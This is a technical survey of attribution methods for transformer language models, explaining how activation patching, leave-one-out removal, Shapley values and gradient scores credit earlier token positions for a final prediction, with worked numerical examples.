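# Position-resolved attribution in transformers: which earlier token positions drive a final-position prediction

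## What it means for an earlier position to influence a prediction

Position-resolved attribution gives each token in a language model's input a number for how much it affected the model's next prediction. If a model summarises a document and inserts a false detail, these numbers could help someone debugging it find out whether the detail came from a sentence in the document or from the model's own earlier words. Attribution is difficult because a transformer, the kind of network behind almost all current large language models, makes its prediction from a single vector at the end of the input, and that vector depends on every token before it. Researchers have many techniques for tracing this dependence, and the techniques often give different results. Some of the differences come from errors, but many arise because "influence" has several exact meanings, so two correct calculations can give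 the same token different numbers.

### How information reaches the end of the input

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", which a competent model completes with "Rome". A tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a numbered position. The model predicts the next token from the final position, which here is the position of "of". A source position is any earlier position whose influence we want to score.

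For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a vector of numbers learned during training. Each position has its own residual stream, a vector that starts as the token's embedding and that each layer adds to. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses $x_i^l$ for this vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, which is the internal state at that layer and position.

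Each layer contains two kinds of block. An MLP block (a small feed-forward network) takes the vector at one position and adds its output back at the same position, so it can rework what is already there but brings in nothing from elsewhere. Only attention moves information between positions. An attention block consists of several heads, and a head at position $i$ in layer $l$ adds

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\; x_j^{l-1} W_V W_O$$

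to the stream at $i$. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies from position $j$, and the attention weight $a_{i,j}$ determines how much of it. The weights come from a separate calculation. The head computes a "query" vector at $i$ and a "key" vector at every $j$, takes their scaled dot products, and applies softmax, which exponentiates the results and divides by their total. The weights are therefore positive and sum to one, so a head can give more to one position only by giving less to the others.

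The causal mask restricts the sum to $j \le i$, so no position can read from a later one. Information from "Colosseum" can reach the final position in a single step if a head there reads from it directly. It can also pass through intermediate positions. For example, a head at "city" might read from "Colosseum" in layer 3, and a head at "of" might then read from "city" in layer 8. In a 12-layer model, a token five places before the end has 4,368 distinct routes through the positions to the final one, even ignoring which head carries each step.

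After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at the final position and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix $W_U$ to get one number, the logit, for each vocabulary token. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities. *IG-Lens* (2026) points out that this readout is a function of one hidden vector and contains no attention and no MLP. Any effect of "Colosseum" on the prediction of "Rome" must therefore occur before the readout.

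### The definition of a position score

A position score is a number $s_i = S(M, x, m, i)$ that depends on a model $M$, an input $x$, a metric $m$ (the single number to be explained, such as the logit of "Rome") and a source position $i$. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines a token attribution method slightly more generally, as a function that takes a model, an input, a set of "sources" within that input and the text the model generated, and returns one score per source. These sources may be whole sentences or paragraphs. The two definitions nearly coincide if every source is a single token and the generated text is one token long.

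The definition doesn't specify what the score should measure, so even random numbers satisfy it. For Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a source has influence if removing it would substantially change the generation, and they measure the change as a fall in log-probability. Removal can be defined in different ways. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cut the source out of the sequence. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the sequence at full length and treats the token at position $i$ as unknown, so it could be any token in the vocabulary. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability given the full prompt to its probability given the prompt with that token unknown. *DeltaTrace* (2026) masks a selected set of prompt tokens, takes the difference in the target's score between the unmasked and masked runs, and divides that difference among the tokens. A positive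 difference means that masking lowers the score. The same sign convention is convenient everywhere, with a positive position score marking a position that supports the prediction.

Some methods produce scores with no sign to interpret. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) compares four techniques on the small model GPT-2. One of them, Information Flow Routes, gives scores that are never negative and do not depend on the target token. In the paper's test, it gave a name the same 7.2% of the total credit for predicting that name as for predicting an unrelated one. Such a score may still be a good guide to which tokens the computation used, but it does not explain why the model predicted one name rather than another.

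Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores have no fixed meaning until the analyst specifies five things: the model quantity to explain, what stays fixed, the target output, the generation process, and which features may receive a score. The last item is easy to overlook. A model that generates several words feeds each one back in as input, so generated words can receive scores as well as the prompt. For example, suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive credit for "noir", most of the credit goes to the French words just before it. If the analyst holds those words fixed and scores only the prompt, the credit moves to "black". Each map correctly describes part of what influences the prediction.

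### What the choice of metric changes

The output at the final position is a distribution over tens of thousands of tokens, and a metric reduces it to one number. Researchers often test metrics on indirect object identification, where the prompt is text such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" and the correct continuation is "Mary".

The logit of "Mary" is the simplest metric, but logits have no absolute scale because softmax ignores any constant added to all of them, as Ferrando and colleagues note. A source position that raised every logit by 1 would get a score of 1 for "Mary" without changing any probability. Chen and colleagues deal with this by subtracting the vocabulary-wide average from the direction that represents the answer.

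The logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", removes the constant and any other effect that raises both names equally. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, imagine a head that raises the logits of all names. This head helps the model predict a name but doesn't favour Mary over John, so its effect cancels in the difference. Likewise, words that merely make a name likely drop out, and the words that separate the two names remain. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this metric most where metrics disagree, but they also give a reason to check it. The difference can grow because the wrong answer's logit falls, so an intervention that simply damages the model may lower a confident wrong answer and look like an improvement.

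With the log-probability of "Mary" the comparison is with the entire vocabulary,

$$\log p_{\text{Mary}} = z_{\text{Mary}} - \log \sum_v e^{z_v},$$

where $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$. Positions that make a name likely now count in full. The metric also flattens out once "Mary" is the clear favourite, because a probability near 1 has little room to rise, however much further the logit goes.

Plain probability is harder to defend. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value, so one position's score depends heavily on the effect of the rest of the prompt. Probability also can't fall below zero, which limits how large a harmful effect it can show. Zhang and Nanda ran the John-and-Mary task on GPT-2 small with activation patching, which replaces an internal activation in one run with its value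 from a run on a different prompt. Their altered prompts left the original answer with an average probability of 0.03, so patching a component could lower that probability by at most 0.03 on average. Earlier work had found two heads that act against the right answer, and probability missed one of them while logit difference detected both.

One can also compare the whole output distribution before and after a change, without choosing a particular answer, usually with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_v p_v \log (p_v / p'_v)$. This is useful for testing whether a position changed anything. But the divergence is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a given answer became more or less likely, and it reflects every change in the output, including those irrelevant to the analysis.

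The measured influence of a position can depend on the metric and on how the prompt is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP outputs at every token position of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL and compared the last token of the subject (the end of "The Eiffel Tower", for example) with the tokens in the middle of the subject. When they corrupted the prompts by substituting another subject, the last token's total effect was 4.33 times that of the middle tokens measured by probability, but 1.22 times measured by logit difference. When they used random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the choice of metric changed which part of the subject had the larger effect.

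Nguyen kept the target token fixed and attributed its logit, log-probability and probability in turn, over 120 questions on OLMoE-1B-7B. The rankings of prompt tokens agreed only moderately, with rank correlations of 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability. The last figure deserves some suspicion, because derivatives taken at the actual input would rank the tokens identically under both metrics. The derivative of a probability is the derivative of its logarithm multiplied by the probability, and multiplying every token's score by the same positive number doesn't change their order. Nguyen instead used Integrated Gradients, which adds up derivatives along a path from a blank input to the real one. The probability varies along that path, so the rankings can differ. However, some of the difference may be numerical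 noise, since even with 200 steps the attributions missed the total they should sum to by a median of 47%. The gap between logit and log-probability has a sounder basis, since their derivatives point in different directions.

### The token at a position and the state at a position

Position 5 can influence a prediction in two senses. The token there matters if changing it and rerunning the model changes the prediction. Changing the token can alter the internal states at position 5 and every later position. The internal state at layer $l$, position 5 matters if the prediction changes when we alter only that vector, keep the other positions at that layer fixed, and run the later layers on the result.

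A toy circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda shows that a token can affect a prediction even when later internal states at its position do not. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". In the first layer, a head copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". In the next layer, a neuron at "Peace" responds to the mixture of the two and raises the logit of "Prize". Nothing else in the model affects the prediction. The token "Nobel" is necessary, because the mixture would not form with another word in its place. But after the first layer, overwriting the internal state at the position of "Nobel" would change nothing, because the information has already been copied to "Peace". An analyst who looked only at second-layer states would conclude that position 1 was irrelevant, which is false of the token there.

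Before the first layer, the internal state at a position is just the token's embedding, so the state's influence on the prediction is the same as the token's. After the last layer, the prediction depends only on the state at the final position, so every earlier state has exactly zero influence, however much the earlier tokens mattered. In the layers between, information moves across positions, so the state at one position may contain a lot of information about other tokens.

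Real models do this too. In the John-and-Mary sentence, GPT-2 small detects at the second "John" that a name has occurred twice. As Zhang and Nanda describe it, one of the heads active at that position attends back to the first "John" and signals the duplication. Later heads read the signal from the second "John" and use it to suppress that name at the end. The state at the second "John" therefore contains information about the first, and changing that state shows what information it carried but not which tokens the information came from.

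A separate step can identify the input tokens that contributed to an internal state. *DePass* (2025) splits the state at each position into additive parts, one for each input token, which shows how much of the state came from each token. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) notes that some internal states encode information from far away in the text, which makes them hard to interpret from the token at their own position. It uses a gradient method to find the tokens responsible, and reports that the scores usually concentrate too much on the most recent token.

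### A worked example with four positions

Suppose one has settled all of this: the metric is the answer's logit, and the object of interest is what a single head at the final position reads from four source positions. There is still more than one answer. Let the head give the four positions attention weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, with nothing left for its own position. The value at each source position, once $W_V$, $W_O$ and the answer's column of $W_U$ have acted on it, is a single number: what that position would add to the answer logit if the head gave it all of its attention. Let these numbers be 0, 5, 1 and 0. The head's output is the weighted sum,

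$$0.4 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 2.1.$$

Each of the four terms in the sum is the contribution of one position. Ferrando and colleagues give the direct contribution of one position through one head as this product of weight, value and answer direction. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) sums the same product over heads and layers to get a total for each token.

The alternative is to intervene by blocking the head from reading one position, letting softmax share the lost weight among the remaining three in proportion to their existing weights, and measuring how much the logit changes. With position 1 blocked, the other weights become 0.667, 0.167 and 0.167, and the logit rises by 1.4 to $2.1 / 0.6 = 3.5$.

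| Source position | Attention weight | Value | Contribution | Logit after blocking | Fall in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 3.50 | −1.40 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 5 | 2.0 | 0.17 | 1.93 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.22 | −0.12 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 2.33 | −0.23 |

Position 1 ties for the highest attention and contributes nothing, but it has a large negative effect under blocking. Trained models have similar positions, known as attention sinks. Position 3 adds 0.1 to the logit but has a negative effect under blocking, meaning the logit would be higher without it.

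None of this is a mistake in the arithmetic. Because the weights sum to one, the head's output is an average of the values, and blocking a position removes it from the average. Writing $a_i$ for the weight, $v_i$ for the value and $z$ for the output, the fall works out as

$$\frac{a_i}{1 - a_i}\,(v_i - z).$$

The sign of the effect depends on whether the position's value is above or below the head's output of 2.1. Position 3 has a value of 1, so its contribution, which is measured against zero, is positive. But the output would be higher if the same attention went to the other positions instead. Position 1 receives 40% of the attention and has a value of zero, so it contributes nothing and considerably lowers the output by taking attention from the other positions.

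The contributions sum to 2.1, exactly the amount to be explained, so it makes sense to say that position 2 supplies 95% of it. The falls sum to about 0.18, which doesn't measure any total effect. Adding falls also doesn't predict the effect of blocking several positions at once. Blocking positions 1 and 3 together raises the logit by 1.9, but their separate effects sum to 1.52.

The results also change if the metric is the difference between the answer's logit and a rival answer's logit. Suppose the same four positions have values of 0, 5, 0 and 0 for the rival's logit. Position 2, which dominated the table, supports both answers equally, so its contribution to the logit difference is zero, and blocking it increases the difference by about 0.07. Position 3 supplies the whole difference of 0.1, and blocking it now reduces the difference to zero, so position 3 is helpful whether measured by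 contribution or by blocking.

Chen and colleagues describe the general distinction similarly. Their scores measure contribution under the computation the model actually performed, and they warn that a large contribution does not show that anything depended on it. They saw this difference in GPT-2 small, where first-layer components received high credit on John-and-Mary sentences and kept it on matched sentences in which no name repeats, much as a constant would. Components that intervention experiments had already linked to the task were credited far less often when no name repeated.

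Intervention also covers more than one measure. Blocking a position changes the head, while replacing the token there changes the position's key and value. The original token at position 1 contributed zero. If its replacement draws the same 0.4 of the attention and has a value of 3, the logit rises by 1.2. If the replacement draws almost no attention, the logit rises by close to 1.4, as it does with blocking. If it draws 0.4 of the attention and has a value of −5, the logit falls by 2.0, which makes the original token slightly more important than position 2 was under blocking.

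## Removing or replacing the token at one position

The most direct way to score a source position is to change the token there and see what happens to the prediction. This is leave-one-out scoring. Run the model on the original prompt $x$ and record the metric $m(x)$. Change the token at position $i$ to get a new prompt $x^{(i)}$, run the model again, and take the difference:

$$s_i = m(x) - m(x^{(i)}).$$

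The procedure then restores the token and moves to the next position. Ferrando and colleagues give this formula with the probability of the predicted token as the metric. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) uses the log-probability of a whole response, holding the response fixed while altering the prompt.

Scoring $n$ positions takes $n$ forward passes plus the original. Jin, Dong and Li (2026) timed this in *RIFT* on questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, running one altered prompt at a time on a single RTX 5080 graphics card. Scoring every token took 4.4 seconds per prompt for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and 11.4 seconds for a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion. Because of the causal mask, changing position $i$ doesn't affect the internal states at earlier positions, so a program can store and reuse them to save time. Removing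 larger pieces, such as sentences or paragraphs, as *AttriBoT* (2024) does, also saves time because it takes fewer passes.

Liaw and colleagues estimate the effects of removing tokens with a number of model evaluations that depends on the accuracy required but not on the length of the prompt. They give each token a weight between 0 (present) and 1 (masked), which makes the metric a smooth function of all the weights. A backward pass gives the first-order effect of every weight at once, and the algorithm estimates the higher-order terms from derivatives in random directions that change all the weights together. For an error of order $\varepsilon$, it needs on the order of $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ evaluations, each of which takes more compute than an ordinary forward pass. This guarantee holds only if the higher-order terms shrink fast enough. The work is mostly theoretical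 so far. Its experiment covers 12 chunks of text on Llama-3.2-1B, and they acknowledge that running all 12 removals may be faster at that size.

### What to put in the token's place

"Change the token" can mean many things. In one of their tasks, Jin and colleagues give the model a list of records such as "river: M", then ask for the letter paired with one of the words. Suppose the question is about "river", the model answers "M", and we want to score the position of "M" in the record.

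| Change | What the model receives | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "river:" runs straight into the next record | The effect of leaving the token out of the text |
| Attention mask | The same length of text, but no other position can read from "M" | The effect of the token's information, with all positions unchanged |
| Zero or padding vector | A fixed vector instead of the embedding of "M" | The effect of "M" compared with that vector |
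| Random token | "river: because" | The effect of "M" compared with an arbitrary token |
| Token of the same class | "river: K" | The effect of "M" compared with another letter |

Deletion also shifts every later token one position earlier. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding, so the shifted tokens all get slightly different input vectors. Many newer models use rotary encoding, which makes attention depend on the distance between two tokens. In these models, deletion brings the tokens after the gap one position closer to those before it, but distances between tokens on the same side of the gap stay the same. The score includes the effect of this shift, which is usually small but unrelated to the deleted token's content.

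Masking a token avoids the shift in position numbers that deleting it causes. Liaw and colleagues show that masking a position in every head of every layer gives exactly the same result as deleting the token while the others keep their old position numbers. Only attention moves information between positions, so nothing at the masked position can reach the others. The mask has to cover every head and every layer. The four-position example in the previous section blocked a single head, and in a full model the same information could have travelled through other heads.

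Replacing a token's embedding with a zero vector to represent "nothing" leaves the position in place. Later positions still attend to it, and the layers turn the zero vector into something that may not be neutral. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) define their erasure score with a zero vector in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) uses the embedding of a padding token, which has a similar problem in language models that saw little or no padding in training.

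Replacing "M" with "K" keeps the record well formed. If the model now answers "K", the score measures how much the answer depended on which letter was there. The presence of a letter may also have helped the model, but the score doesn't measure that effect because both prompts have a letter in that position. Replacing "M" with "because" removes both kinds of information and breaks the format.

The replacement can also affect the metric by raising the logit of a rival answer. If the metric is log-probability, a rise in the logit of "K" lowers the log-probability of "M" even if the logit of "M" hasn't changed, which raises the position's score. Jin and colleagues avoid this in the record tasks by measuring the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a contrast letter that never appears as a value in the records.

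### Unnatural inputs

Ordinary text used to train a language model contains very few records that read "river: because". If removing "M" lowers the metric, the prediction may have depended on "M", or the odd text may have made all of the model's predictions less certain. In the second case, almost any token could get a high score if removing it leaves strange enough text.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured how often altering tokens puts an input out of distribution. They altered between 10% and 50% of the tokens in sentences from film reviews and counted an input as out of distribution if Gemma-2b assigned it a lower likelihood than 99% of the original sentences. For the instruction-tuned version of the model, replacing tokens with an "unknown" or "mask" symbol put 93% to nearly 100% of inputs out of distribution. The range was 63% to 81% when attention to the tokens was set to zero and 20%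 to 81% when the tokens were erased, depending on which attribution method had chosen them. When a second language model rewrote the chosen tokens fluently, only 1% to 11% of inputs were out of distribution.

These numbers overstate the problem for leave-one-out scoring, which alters only one token. They also depend heavily on the model. For a version of Gemma-2b fine-tuned on the classification task, no kind of alteration put more than 2.3% of the inputs out of distribution. I therefore expect unnatural inputs to distort scores most for general-purpose models and for methods that remove many tokens at once.

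The obvious remedy is to replace the token with one that fits the context, and *Double Trouble* (2021) uses the language model BERT to do this. But a model that fills gaps well will often put back the original word or a synonym. If "city" is removed from "The Colosseum is in the city of", a good guess for the missing word is "city", so the score would be zero even if the prediction relied on that word. This kind of replacement therefore reveals less about a token when the context makes it easy to predict.

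*ReAGent* (2024) compared three sources of replacement tokens for a method that repeatedly replaces groups of tokens: predictions from RoBERTa (a relative of BERT), random tokens from the vocabulary, and random tokens with the same part of speech as the original. On a GPT-2 model with 354 million parameters, the method took an average of 244 steps with RoBERTa's predictions, 2,154 with tokens of the same part of speech, and 4,041 with random tokens. RoBERTa's predictions did best on one of the two faithfulness measures (2.36 against 1.95 for random tokens), but random tokens did far better on the other (5.58 against 2.27).

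*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) averages its results over deletion, attention masking and replacement with a mask symbol instead of choosing one method. This reduces the influence of any one method's artefacts, but the average is hard to interpret because each method measures something different. For a question about one prompt, it seems better to choose the relevant comparison, usually another token of the same class, and average over several such replacements.

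### Signed and absolute effects

Several replacements are necessary because the effect of each one depends on both the original token and the new one. In tests by Jin and colleagues, two random replacements of the same tokens gave only moderately similar results for which positions mattered. Each further replacement requires another forward pass per position.

The effect of replacing a token can be averaged over several replacements with or without its sign. If one replacement lowers the metric by 2 and another raises it by 2, the average signed effect is zero, so the original token supports the answer no more than its alternatives do on average. The average absolute effect is 2, so the prediction depends strongly on what is in that position. Explaining why the model gave this answer requires the signed effect, while checking whether it used the position at all requires the absolute effect.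 Jin and colleagues use the absolute effect, averaged over two replacements, as their main measure and record the signed change separately.

Averaging absolute effects leaves a noise floor. If swapping an irrelevant token shifts the metric by normally distributed random amounts with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, the average signed shift approaches zero as replacements accumulate, but the average absolute shift approaches about 0.08. Small absolute scores should therefore be compared with the scores of tokens known not to matter, such as filler words far from the question.

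### Two clues for one answer

Even with a perfect choice of replacement and no noise, changing one token at a time can give the wrong impression. Let $x$ be 1 if the prompt contains a first clue and 0 otherwise, and define $y$ the same way for a second clue. The metric $f$ is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise.

In the first case either clue is enough, for instance because the prompt gives the date of a meeting twice, and $f = x + y - xy$. In the second case the answer needs both clues, and $f = xy$. The two-hop records of Jin and colleagues are an example of the second case, since one record links the key to an intermediate word and another links that word to the letter.

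| | Either suffices: $x + y - xy$ | Both necessary: $xy$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both clues present | 1 | 1 |
| One clue present | 1 | 0 |
| Neither clue present | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out score of each clue | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the two scores | 0 | 2 |
| Effect of removing both | 1 | 1 |

When either of two clues is enough to produce the answer, removing only one doesn't change the output, so both score zero even though the answer depends on having at least one of them. An unchanged output therefore shows only that a token has no influence given everything else in the prompt. It is unsafe to infer from it, as Ferrando and colleagues do, that "the i-th token has no influence".

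When the answer depends on both clues, removing either one destroys it, so each clue gets the full score of 1 and the scores add up to twice the total effect. Each score correctly measures the effect of removing that clue, but the scores can't be treated as shares of a total.

Removing pairs of tokens would settle both cases. The interaction between two clues is

$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0),$$

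which is −1 when either suffices and +1 when both are necessary. Negative values indicate redundancy and positive values indicate that the clues work together. But a prompt of 100 tokens has 4,950 pairs, and if it states a fact three times then no pair of removals will find it. There are 161,700 triples.

Real text contains more complicated combinations. *SPEX* (2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" leaves "fails to impress", which sounds like criticism, so the word gets a large score. But "never" is hardly praise by itself, and its score depends on "fails" also being present.

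### Shapley values

Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, are a way of dividing the total effect among the tokens. Start with a prompt from which every token under study is missing, add the tokens back one at a time in a random order, and record how much the metric changes when token $i$ arrives. The Shapley value of token $i$ is the average of this change over all possible orders. Equivalently,

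$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{i\}} \frac{1}{n \binom{n-1}{|S|}} \bigl( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \bigr),$$

where $P$ is the set of $n$ tokens and $v(S)$ is the metric when only the tokens in $S$ are present. The values always sum to $v(P) - v(\varnothing)$, the difference between the full prompt and the empty one.

Two clues can be added in two orders. If either clue suffices, the first one added produces the answer and the second adds nothing, so each gets $\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 0 = \tfrac12$. If both are necessary, the first adds nothing and the second produces the answer, so each again gets $\tfrac12$. The scores sum to 1 in both cases, which corrects the sums in the table. But because these opposite situations now get identical scores, a user who sees two tokens with a score of one half each can't tell whether deleting one of them would destroy the answer or leave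 it unchanged.

This is a general property of Shapley values. Subtracting one function from the other gives

$$(x + y - xy) - xy = x + y - 2xy,$$

which is 1 when exactly one clue is present and 0 otherwise. The result is the same for any set of clues and for its complement (the clues left out of that set). Functions with this symmetry are called even, and their Shapley values are all zero. Adding an even function to the metric therefore changes how the model responds to removals without changing any token's Shapley value. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) and Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyOG*, both use this fact to save computation, since an estimator can ignore the even part of the metric. For someone trying to understand a prediction, the even part may be what they wanted to know.

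*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) recovers some of it by scoring sets of tokens as well as single ones. The method computes the interaction above for a pair of tokens and averages it over the possible subsets of the other tokens. Redundant pairs get a negative score and cooperating pairs get a positive one.

Shapley values also rely much more on unnatural inputs than leave-one-out scores do. The formula gives every size of $S$ the same total weight, so for a prompt of 100 tokens, half the weight falls on comparisons in which at most 49 of the other 99 tokens are present. *Double Trouble* points out that LIME, which fits a simple model to randomly masked inputs, removes half the tokens on average and often leaves text with large grammatical errors.

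### Estimating Shapley values for tokens

The exact calculation requires computing the metric for all $2^n$ subsets of the $n$ tokens. That takes 16,384 runs for 14 tokens and about $10^{30}$ for 100, so researchers usually estimate the result.

KernelSHAP, the standard estimator of Shapley values, runs the model on a sample of token subsets and fits a linear model with one coefficient per token. These coefficients are the estimated Shapley values. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) explains that the fit gives infinite weight to the full and empty prompts, which forces the coefficients to sum to the difference in output between the two. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) scores whole documents with KernelSHAP, using a rule of thumb of ten model calls per document, or all $2^n$ subsets if that is fewer. Applied to tokens, the same rule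 would require ten times as many model calls as leave-one-out scoring.

It isn't clear that the extra computation produces better scores. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ranked the tokens of film-review sentences by several methods and let an editing model rewrite the highest-ranked tokens until the fine-tuned Gemma-2b changed its classification. The editing model had to rewrite 33% to 37% of the tokens with erasure scores, and 44% to 46% with either KernelSHAP scores or a random ranking. But they rescaled the KernelSHAP scores for the two classes separately before subtracting one from the other. They did this with only one other method, Integrated Gradients, which also did about as badly as random, so the rescaling may explain KernelSHAP's poor result.

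More recent estimators are designed to get more information from each model call. Rundel and colleagues always evaluate a subset together with its complement, which isolates the part of the metric that Shapley values depend on. They choose each new pair based on what is still uncertain after the earlier ones. They report lower average error than the best fixed sampling schemes for the same total computing time, once a model call takes a tenth of a second and the budget is a few thousand calls.

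Thies and colleagues train an ensemble of decision trees to imitate the model on the sampled subsets. They can then calculate the trees' Shapley values exactly, and they use the same samples to correct for the difference between the trees and the model. The correction reliably helps for single tokens. For interactions, it adds noise that grows with the number of tokens, and they recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 tokens.

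These methods are difficult to check because the exact values are available only for short inputs. The text benchmark in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* consists of 14-token excerpts from film reviews, classified by the small model DistilBERT. Good results on this benchmark are only weak evidence that a method is accurate for a large generative model with a prompt of several hundred tokens.

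*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) masks words in passages of 256 to 512 words, runs Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the results, and trains decision trees to predict how the masking affects the model's original answer. It uses up to $8n \log_2 n$ masked prompts, or 16,384 for 256 words and 36,864 for 512. The important interactions and single-word effects are then extracted from the trees. Across four datasets, this predicted the outputs for new masks about 15% to 25% better than a model that only adds up single-word effects, so interactions like those between the two clues are common enough to matter. The earlier method SPEX needed about 20,000 model calls for 100 inputs. On two smaller models, ProxySPEX matched its accuracy with about a tenth as many calls.

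Butler and colleagues also mention that SHAP scores can predict masked outputs worse than a constant guess does. This may be partly because the tests use random masks, which remove about half the words, whereas Shapley values give equal weight to every number of missing words. Shapley values are designed to share credit, not to best predict outputs under a particular kind of masking.

Other methods reduce the computation by changing the problem. *llmSHAP* (2025) calculates Shapley values within a window that slides along the input. A window of one token gives leave-one-out scores, and a window as long as the input gives ordinary Shapley values. With 100 tokens and a window of five, the method runs at most $96 \times 32 = 3{,}072$ prompts. But if everything outside the window stays in place, two redundant clues 50 tokens apart are never removed together, so both still score zero. *TokenShapley*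 (2025) computes exact values in polynomial time, but for a nearest-neighbour model built from the language model's stored representations. The more closely this substitute matches the language model, the more the values reveal about it.

### Words split over several tokens

A tokeniser may split a word such as "table" into "ta" and "ble". *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studies how Llama 2-7B reconstructs the meaning of such words from their tokens. It takes its measurements at the word's last token, which is the first position where the causal mask allows attention to the whole word.

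Leave-one-out scores can exaggerate or hide an important word, depending on how the tokeniser splits it. If the model needs both "ta" and "ble" to recognise "table", removing either piece affects the prediction as much as removing the whole word, so each piece gets the word's full score. If the model can recognise a long name from any two of its three pieces, removing one piece changes little, so all three score near zero even if the prediction depends on the name.

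To get one score per word, *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds the scores of the word's tokens, and *Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the largest. When every token is necessary, the largest leave-one-out score is right and the sum counts the word's effect more than once. When the tokens are redundant, both the sum and the largest score are near zero, because no rule for combining the scores can recover an effect that no single removal produced.

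Adding token scores to get a word's score is more natural for Shapley values, which are shares of a total, but the result still depends on the tokeniser. Suppose an answer needs two words, one of them split into two tokens, and all three tokens are necessary. Each token has a Shapley value of one third, so the split word gets two thirds of the credit and the other word gets one third. If each word counts as a single unit from the start, both get one half.

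Removing or replacing the whole word at once is safer and needs fewer forward passes. *A Multilingual Perspective* does this by covering all of a word's embeddings together. A replacement should have the same number of tokens as the original; otherwise every later position shifts, as it does with deletion. Scores for individual tokens are still useful for seeing how the model recognises a word. *DePass*, which splits internal states into contributions from each input token, finds that scores can spread over a word's tokens and suggests that a high score on one token may mark the part that triggers the model's memory of the whole word.

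## Scoring every position with one backward pass

Gradient methods score all source positions with one forward pass and one backward pass, instead of running the model once per position. They compute how the metric would respond to a tiny change in each token's embedding. But this response can be a poor guide to what would happen if the token were missing, and most of the methods in this section try to correct for that.

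### How the backward pass works

Let $g_i^l$ be the gradient of the metric with respect to the internal state $x_i^l$, with one derivative for each dimension of the state. Computing a position's score requires $g_i^0$, the gradient at the token's embedding.

The calculation starts after the last layer, where only the final position has a nonzero gradient. The chain rule then gives the gradients one layer earlier:

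$$g_i^{l-1} = \sum_{k \ge i} \left(\frac{\partial x_k^{l}}{\partial x_i^{l-1}}\right)^{\!\top} g_k^{l}.$$

The term with $k = i$ covers what a position passes to itself in the next layer, and the other terms cover what later positions receive from it through attention. After one backward step, every position that the final position attends to in the last layer has a gradient. After a step for each layer, every embedding has one. The result accounts for every route from "Colosseum" to the final position without listing them, because each step reuses the totals from the step before.

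Working backward suits attribution because there is only one metric but many positions. Working forward from the embeddings to the outputs would need a separate pass for every dimension of every token. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) timed a forward and a backward pass for one translation prompt on an RTX A4000 graphics card. The forward pass took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass took 0.027, partly because they skipped the parameter gradients, which are needed for training but not for attribution.

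### Turning a gradient into a score

The gradient at one position contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, and there are several ways to reduce them to one.

The gradient norm $\|g_i\|_2$ measures how sensitive the metric is to the most effective small change in the embedding. A small change $\delta$ changes the metric by about $g_i \cdot \delta$. Among changes of length $\varepsilon$, this is largest when $\delta$ points along the gradient, where it equals $\varepsilon \|g_i\|_2$. The norm is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the token supports the prediction. The most effective direction also may not lead towards the embedding of any real token.

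Gradient times input is $x_i \cdot g_i$, where $x_i$ is the embedding. This score estimates how far the metric would fall if the zero vector replaced that embedding, which corresponds to setting $\delta = -x_i$. The estimate is exact if the metric is linear in the embedding.

Some researchers also multiply the embedding and the gradient dimension by dimension, as here, but then take the norm of the products instead of their sum, which can reverse a ranking. For example, suppose one token has embedding (2, 1) and gradient (3, −5), and another has embedding (1, 1) and gradient (2, 1). The products sum to 1 for the first token and 3 for the second, but their Euclidean norms are about 7.8 and 2.2.

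| | Products | Signed sum | Norm of products | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 6, −5 | 1 | 7.8 | 5.8 |
| Second token | 2, 1 | 3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

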